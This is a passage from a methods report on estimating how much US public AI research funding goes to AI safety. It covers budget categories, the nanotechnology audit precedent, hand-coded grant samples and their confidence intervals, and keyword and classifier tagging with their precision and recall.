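| Defense Department, without DARPA | 263.4 | 359.4 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 38.6 | 86.3 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 10.0 | 47.0 |
| All others | 919.2 | 902.7 |
| Total | 1,789.0 | 2,237.0 |

Part of the $448 million difference comes from a change in presentation. The 2026 report's total includes supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular appropriations, while the 2024 report lists them separately. These funds account for $78.3 million of the newer total, including $47.5 million for the Food and Drug Administration that the older report listed under 2023.

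The other $370 million or so comes from agencies revising their own figures, for reasons not given in the reports. Some agencies may have reclassified existing work. For example, the Department of Energy's 2024 figure for research into new high-capability computing fell from $525.6 million to $167.1 million between the two reports, while its figure for computing infrastructure and applications rose from $417.9 million to $754.7 million.

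The choice of report can reverse a trend. With supplemental funds included in both years, the older report shows total AI research funding falling by 6% between 2023 and 2024. Combining its 2023 figure with the newer report's 2024 figure gives a 22% rise instead. Anyone calculating safety research as a share of AI research should use the same report for every year where possible, and say which one they used.

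### How AI got its own category

NITRD began reporting AI research as a separate category with the fiscal 2020 budget request, in response to a 2019 executive order that required a standard way to account for it. NITRD staff worked with agencies to create the category and to count AI research in the other categories, and published examples showing where borderline work belonged. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 then required consistent reporting of AI research, including spending on the National AI Research Institutes.

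Agencies could report safety as a subcategory of AI, as they already do for advanced wireless research within communication networks. In 2024 they reported $363.3 million for advanced wireless, out of the category's $877.0 million. But a subcategory of AI would miss safety work in robotics or software. A separate tag that agencies could apply in all twelve categories would cover more of this work, though adding the tagged money to the existing totals would count it twice.

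Budgets sometimes have a line for an organization that does safety-related work. NIST (2026) planned to increase funding for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The stated aim was to speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI. The line covers only one center, so it can't replace a category that includes university awards.

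### The nanotechnology precedent

The US government once created a safety category for another new technology, nanotechnology, which is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Materials at that scale can have unusual properties and may pose unusual risks. Federal agencies began reporting research on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety risks separately in fiscal 2005, and the category became a full Program Component Area in 2007.

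In *Nanotechnology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked how well this worked. GAO auditors read abstracts or grant applications for 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006, and discussed doubtful cases with agency officials. They judged that 22 projects, or 18%, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These projects accounted for about $7 million of the $37 million that the government had reported.

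Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. An agency would make the same mistake if it counted AI software for inspecting bridges as AI safety research. Officials told the auditors that they had used the safety category because no other category fitted better. They also had no guidance on dividing a project between categories.

The category missed relevant work too. NIH was developing ways to deliver drugs with nanomaterials, and this research would also show how the materials interact with human cells. NIH did not report this work as safety research because safety was not its main purpose. The audit gives a precision of 82% but no recall, because the auditors did not estimate how much safety research the category had missed.

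GAO recommended better guidance, and the White House science office generally agreed with its findings. But the office never issued that guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". In a later audit, GAO found that reported safety funding had grown from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. For 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed, it was still unclear whether safety was the main purpose.

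Even so, the category was probably accurate enough to show that spending rose. If 18% of the money was wrongly included in both years, the corrected amounts would be about $31 million and $74 million, so funding would still have more than doubled. This is only a rough check, because the 18% is a share of projects, not of dollars, and GAO found that agencies had not always reported comparable data.

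### What an AI safety category would need

The nanotechnology audits suggest that agencies should have guidance before they first count AI safety spending, since nobody fixed the problem afterward. They would need a written definition and a rule for mixed-purpose awards. A primary-purpose rule is simple but would leave out work like NIH's drug research, while splitting each award's funding among its purposes could produce more guesses like NSF's round percentages.

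Someone would also have to check individual projects. For nanotechnology, the White House budget office reviewed only category totals, so it could not have noticed that a pollution project was in the wrong category.

Adding a safety tag looks like a modest amount of work, since the twenty agencies or departments that already report money under the AI category would have one more question to answer. Reading the abstracts of all 8,377 competitive awards that NSF funded in fiscal 2025, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,400 hours, or less than one person's working year. Settling disputes and reviewing military projects without public abstracts would take more time. Most of the difficulty would be in getting twenty agencies to apply one definition consistently.

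An official category would also give agencies a reason to manipulate what they count as safety research. If Congress wanted more of it, an agency could relabel its accuracy work as reliability work and report an increase without changing what it funds. If political leaders disliked the term "safety", agencies could leave out relevant awards. The nanotechnology audits do not show that anyone deliberately misreported, since the officials' explanation that the categories fit poorly is plausible.

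Publishing a list of the tagged awards with their amounts would make both kinds of gaming easier to detect. Outside analysts could remove awards that didn't belong and search for ones the agencies had missed.

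## Reading a sample of grants by hand

When there is no official category for safety research, an analyst can estimate its share of AI funding by reading award abstracts. The Federation of American Scientists did this for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 with awards from NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. The directorate made several thousand AI awards in that period, so the analysts read a random sample of the abstracts.

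### How the analysts built and sorted the sample

The analysts started with NSF's public award search, limited it to the computing directorate and entered nine terms. These were "computer vision" and the full names and abbreviations of artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and reinforcement learning. The search returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of them not about AI. They wanted a broad search because they could discard irrelevant awards later but could not recover relevant ones the search missed.

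They then gave every award a random number and kept the 100 lowest numbers from each year, for a sample of 500.

Next, they read each title and abstract and assigned the award a primary research direction, and sometimes a second or third. They counted four directions as trustworthy AI: robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Robustness included handling unfamiliar data and malicious inputs, as well as identifying risks and ways a system might fail. "Capabilities" was for projects to make AI more competent, and "applications" was for projects that used existing AI techniques in another field, such as climatology. They labeled awards that weren't about AI "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

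Two of the sorting rules affect the totals. Many abstracts described plans to involve researchers from underrepresented groups. The analysts did not count these plans as fairness research, because they don't change how a model behaves. The analysts did count general resources, such as university computing clusters, as capabilities. Including them makes the AI total larger, and the trustworthy share smaller, than if only research projects were counted.

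The federation published its list of 500 sampled awards with the label it gave each one, so anyone who prefers a different definition can reclassify them.

### Results for 2018 to 2022

Trustworthy AI's yearly share by primary aim ranged from 10 to 15%, with no clear trend. Including partial aims, its share was 18% over all five years combined. Robustness averaged about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each.

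Privacy's share rose sharply from around 2020, and the analysts could not determine why. The federation's summary gives a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, but the body of the study gives one from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, so the final figures conflict.

The privacy figure matters because a middle definition excludes privacy, and ETO's mostly does too. If the 2022 total was between 10 and 15%, removing five or six percentage points for privacy leaves roughly 4 to 10%. In 2018, removing privacy would have lowered the total by less than one point. The share for everything except privacy may therefore have fallen while the published total stayed flat. A middle definition would also exclude fairness, leaving robustness and interpretability at about 8% on average.

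These percentages can't be compared directly with the $20 million a year for NSF's dedicated programs, because the $800 million that the $20 million came from covers all of NSF. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* gives a similar figure, over $800 million, for AI-related activities across the agency in fiscal 2023. Taking 10 to 15% of that total would give $80 million to $120 million, but this assumes that the other directorates fund trustworthy AI at the same rate as the computing directorate, when they may mostly fund work that uses AI as a tool.

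Even if the computing directorate supplied only half of the $800 million and the other directorates funded no trustworthy AI, the total would still be $40 million to $60 million, two to three times what the dedicated programs received.

All of this describes an older portfolio. The sample ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How much chance affects the percentages

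A hundred awards a year sounds like a reasonable sample, but only the AI awards among them count. Suppose 60 of a year's 100 awards concern AI, and four of those 60 are mainly about robustness. The share in the sample is 6.7%, close to the published average. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from that. Wilson's formula for the interval works well with small counts:

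(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of AI awards and *z* is 1.96. For four awards out of 60, the interval runs from about 3% to 16%.

The next table does the same for other invented counts, chosen to resemble the published percentages.

| Awards per year, out of 60 on AI | Interval for one year | Interval for five years combined |
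|---|---|---|
| 8 on trustworthy AI of any kind (13%) | 7–24% | 10–18% |
| 4 on robustness (7%) | 3–16% | 4–10% |
| 1 on fairness (2%) | 0.3–9% | 0.7–4% |

Only the five-year averages are informative, because the yearly figures vary too much by chance. If the sample contained four robustness awards one year and eight the next, robustness research would appear to have doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The lack of a trend in the overall share is also only weak evidence that the share was stable, since the true share could have risen from 10% to 15% without a trend appearing in the samples.

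The rise in privacy research may be real, but it is probably based on only a few awards. Each year's sample could contain at most 100 AI awards, so an award of average size would have received at least 1% of the money. A share of 0.1% in 2018 suggests one very small award. If the 2022 sample had four privacy awards and the 2018 sample had essentially none, that would still be fairly weak evidence of a change. If four awards were randomly divided between two samples of equal size, all four would end up in the same sample about one time in eight.

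The federation's analysts chose 100 awards a year because they could read that many, and they did not expect the proportions to change much in a sample two or three times as large. This is reasonable for a big category like capabilities, but a 2% category amounts to about one award a year, and one more would double it.

Measuring the robustness share to within two percentage points each year would mean reading the abstracts of about half of the 1,000 awards. At ten minutes each, that would take around 83 hours for each year of data, which is a lot for a think tank's side project but not for an agency.

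Random sampling works worst for the narrow definition. Silva and Oduro found that narrow safety research made up 0.5% of conference papers in 2020. At that rate, a sample of 300 AI awards would include one or two safety awards. An analyst who found none could conclude only that the true share was probably below 1%.

### Large awards

The intervals in the table weight every award equally, but the federation reported shares of money. Estimates of such shares are usually less certain because awards differ so much in size.

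A much larger hand count of medical research shows the difference. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* (Vargas, Schully and colleagues, 2019) estimated what share of NIH's disease-prevention research dealt with the leading causes of death. The 95% interval was 24.0 to 27.8% of projects but 24.8 to 31.5% of dollars. For research on high body mass, it was 4.7 to 6.0% of projects and 3.7 to 9.4% of dollars, so the dollar interval was about four times as wide even with 11,082 hand-coded projects.

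If a sample of 60 AI awards contained one $17 million institute and 59 grants the size of NSF's average research grant in 2025, about $576,000 over three years, the institute would account for a third of the money. The trustworthy share for that year would then depend largely on how the reader classified the institute.

One option is to leave out unusually large awards. *NIH support of mobile, imaging, pervasive sensing, social media and location tracking* (2018), a study of health research using phones and sensors, excluded a single $239 million project because it was so much larger than the rest. This makes the percentages more stable but removes real spending from the total. Reading every large award and sampling only the small ones would be better.

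Vargas and colleagues used a similar method, based on relevance instead of size. They used software to sort 64,744 projects into likely and unlikely prevention research, then coded 71% of the likely ones and 5% of the unlikely ones. Each project in the 5% sample counts as twenty in the final estimate. For AI safety, this approach would find many more relevant awards for the same amount of reading and still catch some that the software missed.

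### What abstracts leave out

The federation's analysts warned that they may have missed aims described only in the full applications. Sawyer-Morris, Ulukaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing research translation in addiction and pain* that NIH's public abstracts run to no more than 30 lines and leave out much of a project's detail.

Classifying grants by their abstracts could miss some safety research and count some work that isn't. A robotics team might spend a year on safety testing and not mention it in the abstract. Another team might call its system "trustworthy" in the abstract but do little to make it so. An analyst could roughly estimate how often this happens by asking a few dozen grantees for their full project descriptions and classifying those grants again.

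Agency staff can often see more of a grant than its abstract. In *Portfolio analysis of NCI-funded implementation science grants studying sustainability of cancer control* (2026), coders with access to full applications at the National Cancer Institute could describe projects in more detail than earlier analyses based on abstracts.

But even unpublished documents don't always contain enough information to classify a grant. *NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science* (Donenberg, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) classified 226 awards for research on getting HIV prevention and treatment into routine use. The coders read the abstracts, the projects' specific aims and the rules on who could take part, but for 29 awards they still couldn't tell whether the participants would be people with HIV. An NSF abstract is unlikely to be clearer about how much of a project's effort goes into safety.

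Short descriptions also omit some of the AI work itself. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) studied the notices in which US agencies invite grant applications. They found that some full notices mentioned AI when the published summaries and related spending records did not.

### Why two people should read the same awards

The federation described many of its classifications as judgment calls and did not report testing whether two readers would make the same ones. In one of its examples, a new method performs better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. The federation would classify this work as capabilities research, with interpretability as a secondary aim. A second reader might consider interpretability the primary aim, and under a primary-purpose rule the whole award would then move into the trustworthy total.

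Suppose two readers sort the same 60 AI awards. Each tags eight as trustworthy, or 13%, but they agree on only six. Counting only the awards that both tagged gives 10%, and counting those that either tagged gives 17%. That range comes entirely from differences in judgment and is wider than the published 10 to 15%, but it would go unnoticed with only one reader.

Health researchers who classify grants often have a second person code some or all of them. For *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (2026), two people independently decided which grants concerned blood clots in the veins, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.95). But blood clots are a well-defined subject. Donenberg and colleagues judged vaguer matters, such as study design, and their coders' raw agreement ranged from 78% to 100% across categories. Deciding whether a grant concerns trustworthy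 AI is probably more like judging study design than identifying research on blood clots.

Their coders also practiced before starting the main work. Five analysts independently coded the same five awards, discussed their differences and added detail to the written instructions. They did this three times with new awards. A second analyst later coded about 40 of the awards independently. Agreement should be measured before the readers discuss their answers, because a consensus reached afterward doesn't show whether the instructions were clear.

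Agreement between two readers doesn't prove that they are right, since the word "safe" in the title of a drone project could fool them both. In *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026) had people and ChatGPT-4.0 describe the main innovation in each of a set of grants. They point out that there was no definitive answer to check the descriptions against. Human raters who did not know who had written each description preferred ChatGPT's, so trained human readers aren't necessarily the best available standard.

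### Later counts of public AI funding

No one appears to have published a later hand-coded estimate of the safety share of public AI awards, in the US or elsewhere. The closest US work is by Bateyko and Levy, who searched 40,514 funding notices from 2009 to 2024 for AI terms, read the 633 that matched and kept 407. They were studying how agencies promote and restrict the use of AI, so they did not estimate the safety share. Their data contains no notices from NSF or NIH, and a notice describes what an agency hopes to fund, which may differ from what it funds.

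*Public Funding for AI in Canada 2011-2022* identified 4,112 publicly funded AI projects by screening titles, keywords and summaries in English and French. It recorded each project's funding, agency and program. An analyst could sort a sample of these projects into the federation's categories for a first comparison with another country.

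## Tagging grants by keyword

A keyword search can cover every award in a database, unlike a hand-read sample. The analyst writes a list of terms, runs a program that looks for them in each record, and sets a rule for which matches count. Keyword searches can also save staff time. In 2009, NIH began assigning awards to spending categories by comparing the terms in each application with a list for each category. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the savings at about $30 million a year.

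### How the OECD built a list for AI

Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) used keywords to find AI research in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. Their study, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, was a trial of Fundstat, an OECD system for analyzing government research funding project by project. They counted projects that developed AI tools and projects that used existing ones to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine.

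OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how the team made the list:

1. They combined two existing lists of AI terms, one from NIH's medical subject headings and one from an academic paper.
2. They turned each term into a vector (a row of numbers) with a standard model called word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.
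3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals, and picked out those closest to the terms already listed.
4. They removed terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the last two steps with text from the funding databases.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which have other meanings too.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

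cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Suppose "neural network" has the vector (4, 3), "deep learning" (3, 4) and "irrigation" (3, −4). The first two have a similarity of 0.96, so "deep learning" would be a good candidate for the list. "Neural network" and "irrigation" have a similarity of 0. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers. The analyst chooses how similar a term must be to count as a candidate.

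A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one core term or two non-core terms. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" were core terms. "Neural network" was not one, because it can also mean a network of brain cells.

By this method, AI funding in the 13 streams rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. This seventeen-fold increase overstates the growth because some databases did not cover the whole period. In the nine streams with data for a long enough common period, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Two US agencies, NIH and NSF, supplied more than three-quarters of all the AI funding the team found internationally.

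Language also limits what a keyword list can find. One of the 13 streams was KAKENHI, a Japanese grant program. *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT* (Kimura-Ida, 2026) reports that KAKENHI project descriptions are mostly in Japanese, so an analyst needs either a Japanese keyword list or translated descriptions to search them.

### Why safety is harder to find than AI

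AI has some terms that rarely mean anything else, but most of the common words in safety research have other technical meanings.

| Term | Meaning in AI safety research | Other meanings in research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm from an AI system | Food, drug or workplace safety |
| Robust | Reliable with unfamiliar or malicious inputs | Statistically stable, or simply thorough |
| Alignment | Matching a system's behavior to human intentions | Matching up DNA sequences, or the orientation of galaxies |
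| Trust | Whether people can rely on a system | Trust between people, or a trust fund |
| Control | Keeping a system under human direction | Steering a machine, or a comparison group in an experiment |
| Bias | Unfair treatment of some groups | Measurement error, or a voltage in a circuit |

Requiring an AI term as well does not solve the problem, because researchers in many fields now use machine learning. For example, an NSF award of up to $605,000 funds a project on dark energy, and its abstract contains "robust", "alignment", "bias", "artificial intelligence" and "neural networks". Here "intrinsic alignment" means a tendency of galaxies to point in related directions, and "galaxy bias" means the difference between where galaxies are and where matter is. A rule requiring one AI term and two ambiguous safety terms would tag this award as safety research.

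Keyword tagging produces similar errors in biology. NIH's *Machine learning approaches for improved accuracy and speed in sequence annotation* (2022) is a $252,065 award for work on the "alignment" of biological sequences, which means lining them up to see where they match. In engineering, NSF's *Risk-Sensitive Learning-Augmented Adaptive Control Algorithms and Applications in Stochastic Networks* contains "risk" and "control", but the risks are things like sudden changes in demand on a supply network.

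Some keyword matches are borderline. The University of Illinois' *Hu earns prestigious NSF CAREER award* describes a $500,000 grant for combining machine learning with robust control theory, which engineers use to design controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Under a middle definition, this could count as safety research if the researcher uses the theory to guarantee how learned systems behave, but not if the main aim is better performance.

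Even when "safety" refers to an AI system, the word does not show which definition an award meets. In Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, safety includes avoiding collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The award, from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, fits the middle definition but not the narrow one.

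Dropping ambiguous words from the keyword list makes the search miss real safety research. Northwestern University's *Five young researchers receive NSF CAREER awards* (2026) describes a project called OPENALIGN, on aligning large language models with human preferences. An analyst who removed "alignment" to exclude grants about galaxies and DNA could miss it. The phrase "preference alignment" would find it without also returning the galaxy grants. The list could also include "distribution shifts", a term in the project's NSF abstract that means changes in the data a system encounters.

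Other safety research may use none of the expected words. One NSF abstract opens with the problem of getting autonomous systems to operate "safely and reliably" and avoid "catastrophic failures". An exact search for "safety", "robust" or "trustworthy" would miss that passage. Searching for words that begin with "safe" would match "safely", but would also match "safeguard" in a grant about historic buildings.

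Keyword searches are particularly likely to miss interpretability grants. NSF's call for proposals on safe learning systems describes "reverse-engineering" and "inspecting" the internal logic of learned models. A researcher could write an abstract in those terms without using "safety" or "interpretability". The earlier sample abstract about tracing how a language model recalls facts contains neither word.

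Using word2vec to add similar words to the list could introduce errors. Word2vec groups words by how people use them, and researchers probably use "robust" much as they use "accurate" or "efficient". Its suggestions for "robust" could therefore include words that describe capability rather than safety, so a safety list would need more pruning than an AI list.

### A large keyword search of NSF grants

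In 2024, minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee searched NSF grants for work related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The search is a useful test of keyword tagging because it covered NSF's whole portfolio and several outsiders later examined the results.

The staff looked for the most common words and phrases in the project descriptions, chose the relevant ones and added terms from two published glossaries. The final list had 699 terms. The staff then reduced the pool in stages.

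| Stage | Grants left | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grants awarded from January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 | 100% |
| Contained a keyword | 29,099 | 90% |
| Contained more than one | 25,981 | 81% |
| Passed a check on context, such as "cultural bias" instead of "cultural" and "bias" separately | 12,295 | 38% |
| Still had more than one keyword | 6,580 | 20% |
| Remained after a search for words with several meanings, such as "barrier" | 3,514 | 11% |
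| Remained after staff read 1,461 grants individually | 3,483 | 11% |

The final 3,483 grants were worth $2.05 billion. The staff individually read every grant over $1 million, covering 62% of the money but only about 40% of the grants.

The first two filters removed very little. The list included "status", "institutional" and "historically", which can appear in an abstract on almost any subject. Requiring a second keyword removed only 3,118 grants. A two-term rule like the OECD's works only if the ambiguous terms are fairly uncommon outside the subject.

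Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* checked a random 100 of the flagged grants. The blogger judged that 40 matched the committee's label, 40 did not, and 20 were borderline. Estimated precision is therefore 40%, or 60% if the borderline cases count as matches, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals of 31 to 50% and 50 to 69%. The blogger was the only reader and described the judgments as subjective, but said most cases weren't close.

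Committee staff read 1,461 grants and rejected only 31, or about 2%. The unread grants cannot easily explain why the blogger's result was different. The grants staff read and kept made up 41% of the final list. If all of them met the blogger's standard, precision would be above 40% unless almost none of the unread grants met it. More likely, the committee's readers and the blogger applied different standards.

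ProPublica, a news organization, used one of the models behind ChatGPT to explain how each flagged grant fitted the committee's themes. Its reporters then read the full summaries of many grants, especially those the model gave no explanation for. They found a study of how mint plants evolved, probably flagged for "diversify" and "female", and a biosensor project that used "POC" to mean "point of care" rather than "people of color". These examples show how errors happened, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate because the reporters were looking for mistakes.

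A staff report by the House Science Committee Democrats criticized the Senate staff for publishing their keywords but not the formula for checking context or the full list of words with several meanings, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. It also estimated that more than 70 grants did not belong on the list even by the Senate committee's own standard. That seems too high, because the committee had already removed 31 of them. Applying the 2% rejection rate to the 2,053 unread grants gives about 44.

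None of these checks estimated recall, because all three covered only grants the search had flagged. If 40% of the flagged grants matched the label, the share of NSF grants matching it falls from 11% to about 4%, but any matching grants the search missed would raise that share.

### Standard sentences about benefits to society

About 90% of the false matches in the Astral Codex Ten sample came from a brief statement that the project would help women or minorities. One such grant funded research on security flaws in devices that run on ambient energy, such as radio waves. Its abstract ended with a promise of school outreach to promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science.

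Such statements are common because the law requires NSF to consider a project's "broader impacts", such as its contribution to public health, national defense or participation in science by underrepresented groups. House Science Committee Democrats found that most of the flagged grants were listed because of these statements rather than their central research. They did not give a percentage, but the blog's sample is consistent with their finding.

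Sometimes the agency writes the standard text itself. ProPublica traced the likely keywords in a flood-reduction project to NSF's description of the program that funded it. The same description appeared in more than two dozen other flagged grants.

Wording about trustworthy AI can cause the same error. NSF's *Developing a Standardized AI-ready Pipeline for Organizing, Representing, and Training* is a $120,857 award for a graduate student to work on software that predicts how genetic circuits behave. Its abstract contains "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe and secure", "transparency" and "interpretable". The project uses interpretable machine learning, but its main aim is better biological design, so the award would fail a test that requires safety to be the main subject.

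Other fields in the award's record can also cause false matches. The recipient is the Trustees of Boston University, and one funding line is "NSF TRUST FUND". According to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, the simple search covers institutions and programs as well as titles and abstracts. A search of the whole record for words beginning with "trust" would match both names, whatever the project was about.

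Wrongly tagging a larger award could distort a total more. NSF's *MESA (Multidisciplinary Environment for Scientific Advancement)* provides $4.6 million for a system that helps scientists store and use data. Its abstract includes a plan to train students and staff in "trustworthy, agentic AI for science". Counting the award as safety research because of that phrase would add as much money to the total as eight average NSF grants. These two awards show that the problem exists, but an analyst would need to read a random sample of tagged awards to find out how common it is.

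Standard text in abstracts can occasionally help identify safety grants. Some NSF abstracts state that a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy supports the research. Searching for that statement could identify awards from the partnership's safety program very precisely, but it would miss safety research funded any other way.

### Making and testing a safety list

Before searching the records, an analyst should limit the search to titles and abstracts, delete boilerplate, and check for missing or repeated text. In *Federal RePORTER*, analysts working with 1,262,655 US project records removed 42,536 that had no abstract and 71,902 duplicates. A keyword search of abstracts misses awards that have none, so at least their titles need a separate check.

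The House Science Committee Democrats found that 14% of the award descriptions in the Senate database were duplicates, but records with the same description can be separate payments. For example, NIH lists the DNA project's abstract under both 2021 and 2022, with a different amount each year. Deleting one record would understate total funding, while keeping both would count the project twice in a tally of awards.

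The next step is to test each term separately, because testing the whole list at once would hide differences between terms. Suppose "robust" appears in 200 AI abstracts, and only six of a random 30 are safety research. The term's precision is about 20%, so it should count only in combination with another term. If "adversarial examples" appears in 25 abstracts and 23 are safety research, it can be a core term.

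After setting the rule, the analyst should read a random sample of the tagged awards to estimate precision and a larger random sample of the untagged ones to estimate recall. In the earlier hypothetical search, 80 of 1,000 awards were tagged, 40 of them correctly. If the analyst read 100 of the 920 untagged awards and found one that the search had missed, the full 920 could still contain anywhere from 2 to 50 missed awards, which would put recall anywhere from 95% down to 44%. As in the NIH prevention study, the analyst can narrow that range by sampling more heavily from the awards that the search is more likely to have missed, such as those with one ambiguous term.

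A quicker check is to test the keywords on known safety awards. NSF published a list of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, worth $10.9 million, and good keywords should find nearly all of them. This test probably overstates how well the keywords work, though, because the program asked applicants to write about safety. Researchers funded through general computing programs had less reason to use the word.

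Publishing the terms, matching rule, exclusions and tagged awards lets others find mistakes with little effort. The blogger read 100 grants from the Senate database in an hour and estimated that one person could read the whole list in about 34 hours.

For comparisons over time, the analyst should freeze the keyword list and apply it to every year. If the analyst added "jailbreak" only from 2026 onward, for example, part of the measured growth would come from the new term. Later additions should go into a second list, also applied to every year, so that readers can compare the two series.

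A fixed keyword list cannot correct for changes in how people write. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that the share of new grants flagged rose from 0.29% in 2021 to 27% in 2024, and attributed the rise to deliberate policy. Some of the rise could also have come from grants including more outreach sentences that contain the listed words. Keyword counts of AI safety grants have the same weakness, especially when agencies change their official vocabulary, so the analyst should read a new sample of flagged and unflagged grants from each period.

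## Tagging grants with trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each clue, whereas a keyword rule treats every match alike. A large language model can apply a written definition to each abstract. Classifiers and language models are both fast enough to tag a whole grant database. The best-known counts of AI safety research made with these tools cover papers rather than grants, and tests on grants have had mixed results.

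### How ETO built its classifier

ETO's *Documentation* describes a method that needed only a few thousand hand-labeled articles:

1. ETO gathered articles that might concern AI safety, including general AI articles and recent ones from safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories.
2. Staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each article as safety research or not, following ETO's written definition.
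3. They added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles, then set aside 15% of the collection for writing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
4. They wrote 83 labeling rules. Of these, 69 checked for words, text patterns or dates, and 14 checked whether an article belonged to a group with similar wording.
5. Software combined the rules' verdicts into a "weak" label for each article, meaning a best guess that may be wrong. ETO then trained a logistic regression on the weak labels.

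A rule might add a vote for safety when a title contains "adversarial examples", or a vote against it when an abstract mentions food safety. No single rule has to be reliable. The average article received votes from about five rules, and 99% of articles received at least one vote.

A logistic regression adds up weighted clues into a score *z* and converts the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

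A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Training sets the weights.

Judged against the staff's labels, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the validation articles.

Those labels were uncertain. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO doesn't give the share of safety articles in its validation set, but the accuracy scores imply about 31%. At that share, 75% agreement would mean a kappa of only about 0.42. People would probably also disagree about some of the articles the classifier appears to get wrong.

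ETO ran the classifier on its collection of research articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the classifier found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts. ETO warns that the total includes some false positives.

### A language model's reading of conference papers

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), at the Georgetown center that runs ETO, later tested language models on other subjects in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify it from the summary. Precision was 88% and recall 100% for papers on developing large language models, while precision was 86% and recall 73% for papers on chip design. The method required much less hand labeling than training a classifier would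 have.

In 2026, the makers of an online tracker did something similar for AI safety. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model put each paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
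- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

The tracker's makers acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is unclear. They leave out preprints, workshop papers and rejected papers, where much safety research appears. They published the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but they report no precision or recall in their write-up.

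Comparing the tracker's 4.2% with ETO's 2% doesn't show whether safety research doubled or which count is more accurate. ETO includes much of the work on explainability and bias that the tracker puts in other classes, so the tracker's share should be lower on definition alone. It is higher, probably because the tracker covers three selective conferences, where safety research may be more common than in AI research generally, and because its data runs through 2026, while much of the growth came after ETO's data ends.

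Neither share measures money, and one award can produce ten papers or none. Governments also didn't pay for all of this work. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the tracker's safety papers, and authors from OpenAI on 74.

### Why the same tagger does worse on a real grant database

Suppose a tagger finds 80% of safety awards and has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of the other awards. If 200 awards in a pool of 10,000 are safety research, the tagger flags 160 of them, along with 490 of the other 9,800. Its precision, the share of flagged awards that are safety research, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

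In a pool where 30% of the awards are safety research, the same tagger would flag 2,400 awards correctly and 350 wrongly, for a precision of 87%.

If every award in the first pool were worth $500,000, the flagged awards would add up to $325 million for safety research, while the true total would be $100 million.

Developers often test taggers on collections with an unusually high share of relevant items because a random sample can contain few to learn from. If 2% of AI articles concern safety, a random sample of 2,806 would contain only about 56 safety articles.

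### Correcting the flagged share

An analyst who knows the tagger's error rates can work backward from the share it flagged to the true share. Let *q* be the flagged share, *p* the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The tagger flags safety awards at rate *r* and the rest at rate *f*, so:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For the hypothetical tagger, this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.02. The correction recovers the true 2%, but it doesn't show which of the 650 flagged awards were flagged correctly.

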